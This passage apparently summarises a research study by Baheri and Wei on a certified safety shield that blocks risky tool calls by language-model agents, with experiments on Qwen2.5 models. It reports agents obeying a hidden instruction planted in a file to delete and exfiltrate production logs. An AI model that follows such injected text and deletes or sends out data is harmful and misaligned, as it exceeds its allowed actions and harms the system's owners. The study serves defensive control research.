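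It then calculates the highest risk that any agent could create with the allowed calls over the whole task, and blocks calls until that risk is within the limit. The calculation includes combinations of risks, so they can't add up unnoticed. Because it covers every possible agent, the certificate stays valid if the developer replaces the language model. But the certificate covers only the "avoid" part of reach-avoid. A shield that allows nothing except HALT would always qualify, so where possible the program blocks calls whose removal still leaves a path to the goal.

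Baheri and Wei built their shield from 4,000 logged runs in which a competent scripted agent never took either of the two routes to harm. A method that treated the estimated probabilities as exact certified that the risk was zero, but an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield blocked about 4% of state-call combinations, including the dangerous ones.

They then tested it with the scripted agent and with three Qwen2.5 language models, each at two settings for randomness. In 39 of each agent's 150 runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. Without the shield, between zero and 84.7% of each agent's runs were unsafe. With it, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe. The largest language model obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 runs that contained it when there was no shield, and it completed as many tasks with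 the shield as without it. At the less random setting, the medium-sized model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because when the shield blocked its call, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. At the same setting, the smallest model was always safe but never completed the task.

Instead of tracking hidden state, the method assumes that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the chosen facts and the next call, and not on anything else in the transcript. An engineer can use logs to disprove this assumption but not to prove it. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical test detected the problem in four of the seven combinations with enough data. If the engineer can limit how far the assumption fails, the certificate can allow for the failure, but the certified risk can then be much higher. Over ten calls, a total variation of 0.1 in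 the probabilities (the sum of their absolute differences) can add as much as 0.5 to the certified risk.

Suppose deleting a file is harmless if a backup exists, but the agent cannot observe whether there is one. If backups existed in 99% of the logged cases, the estimated risk of deletion will be low, even on a system with no backups. A support-based shield would treat both states as possible and block the deletion on every system, including those with a backup.
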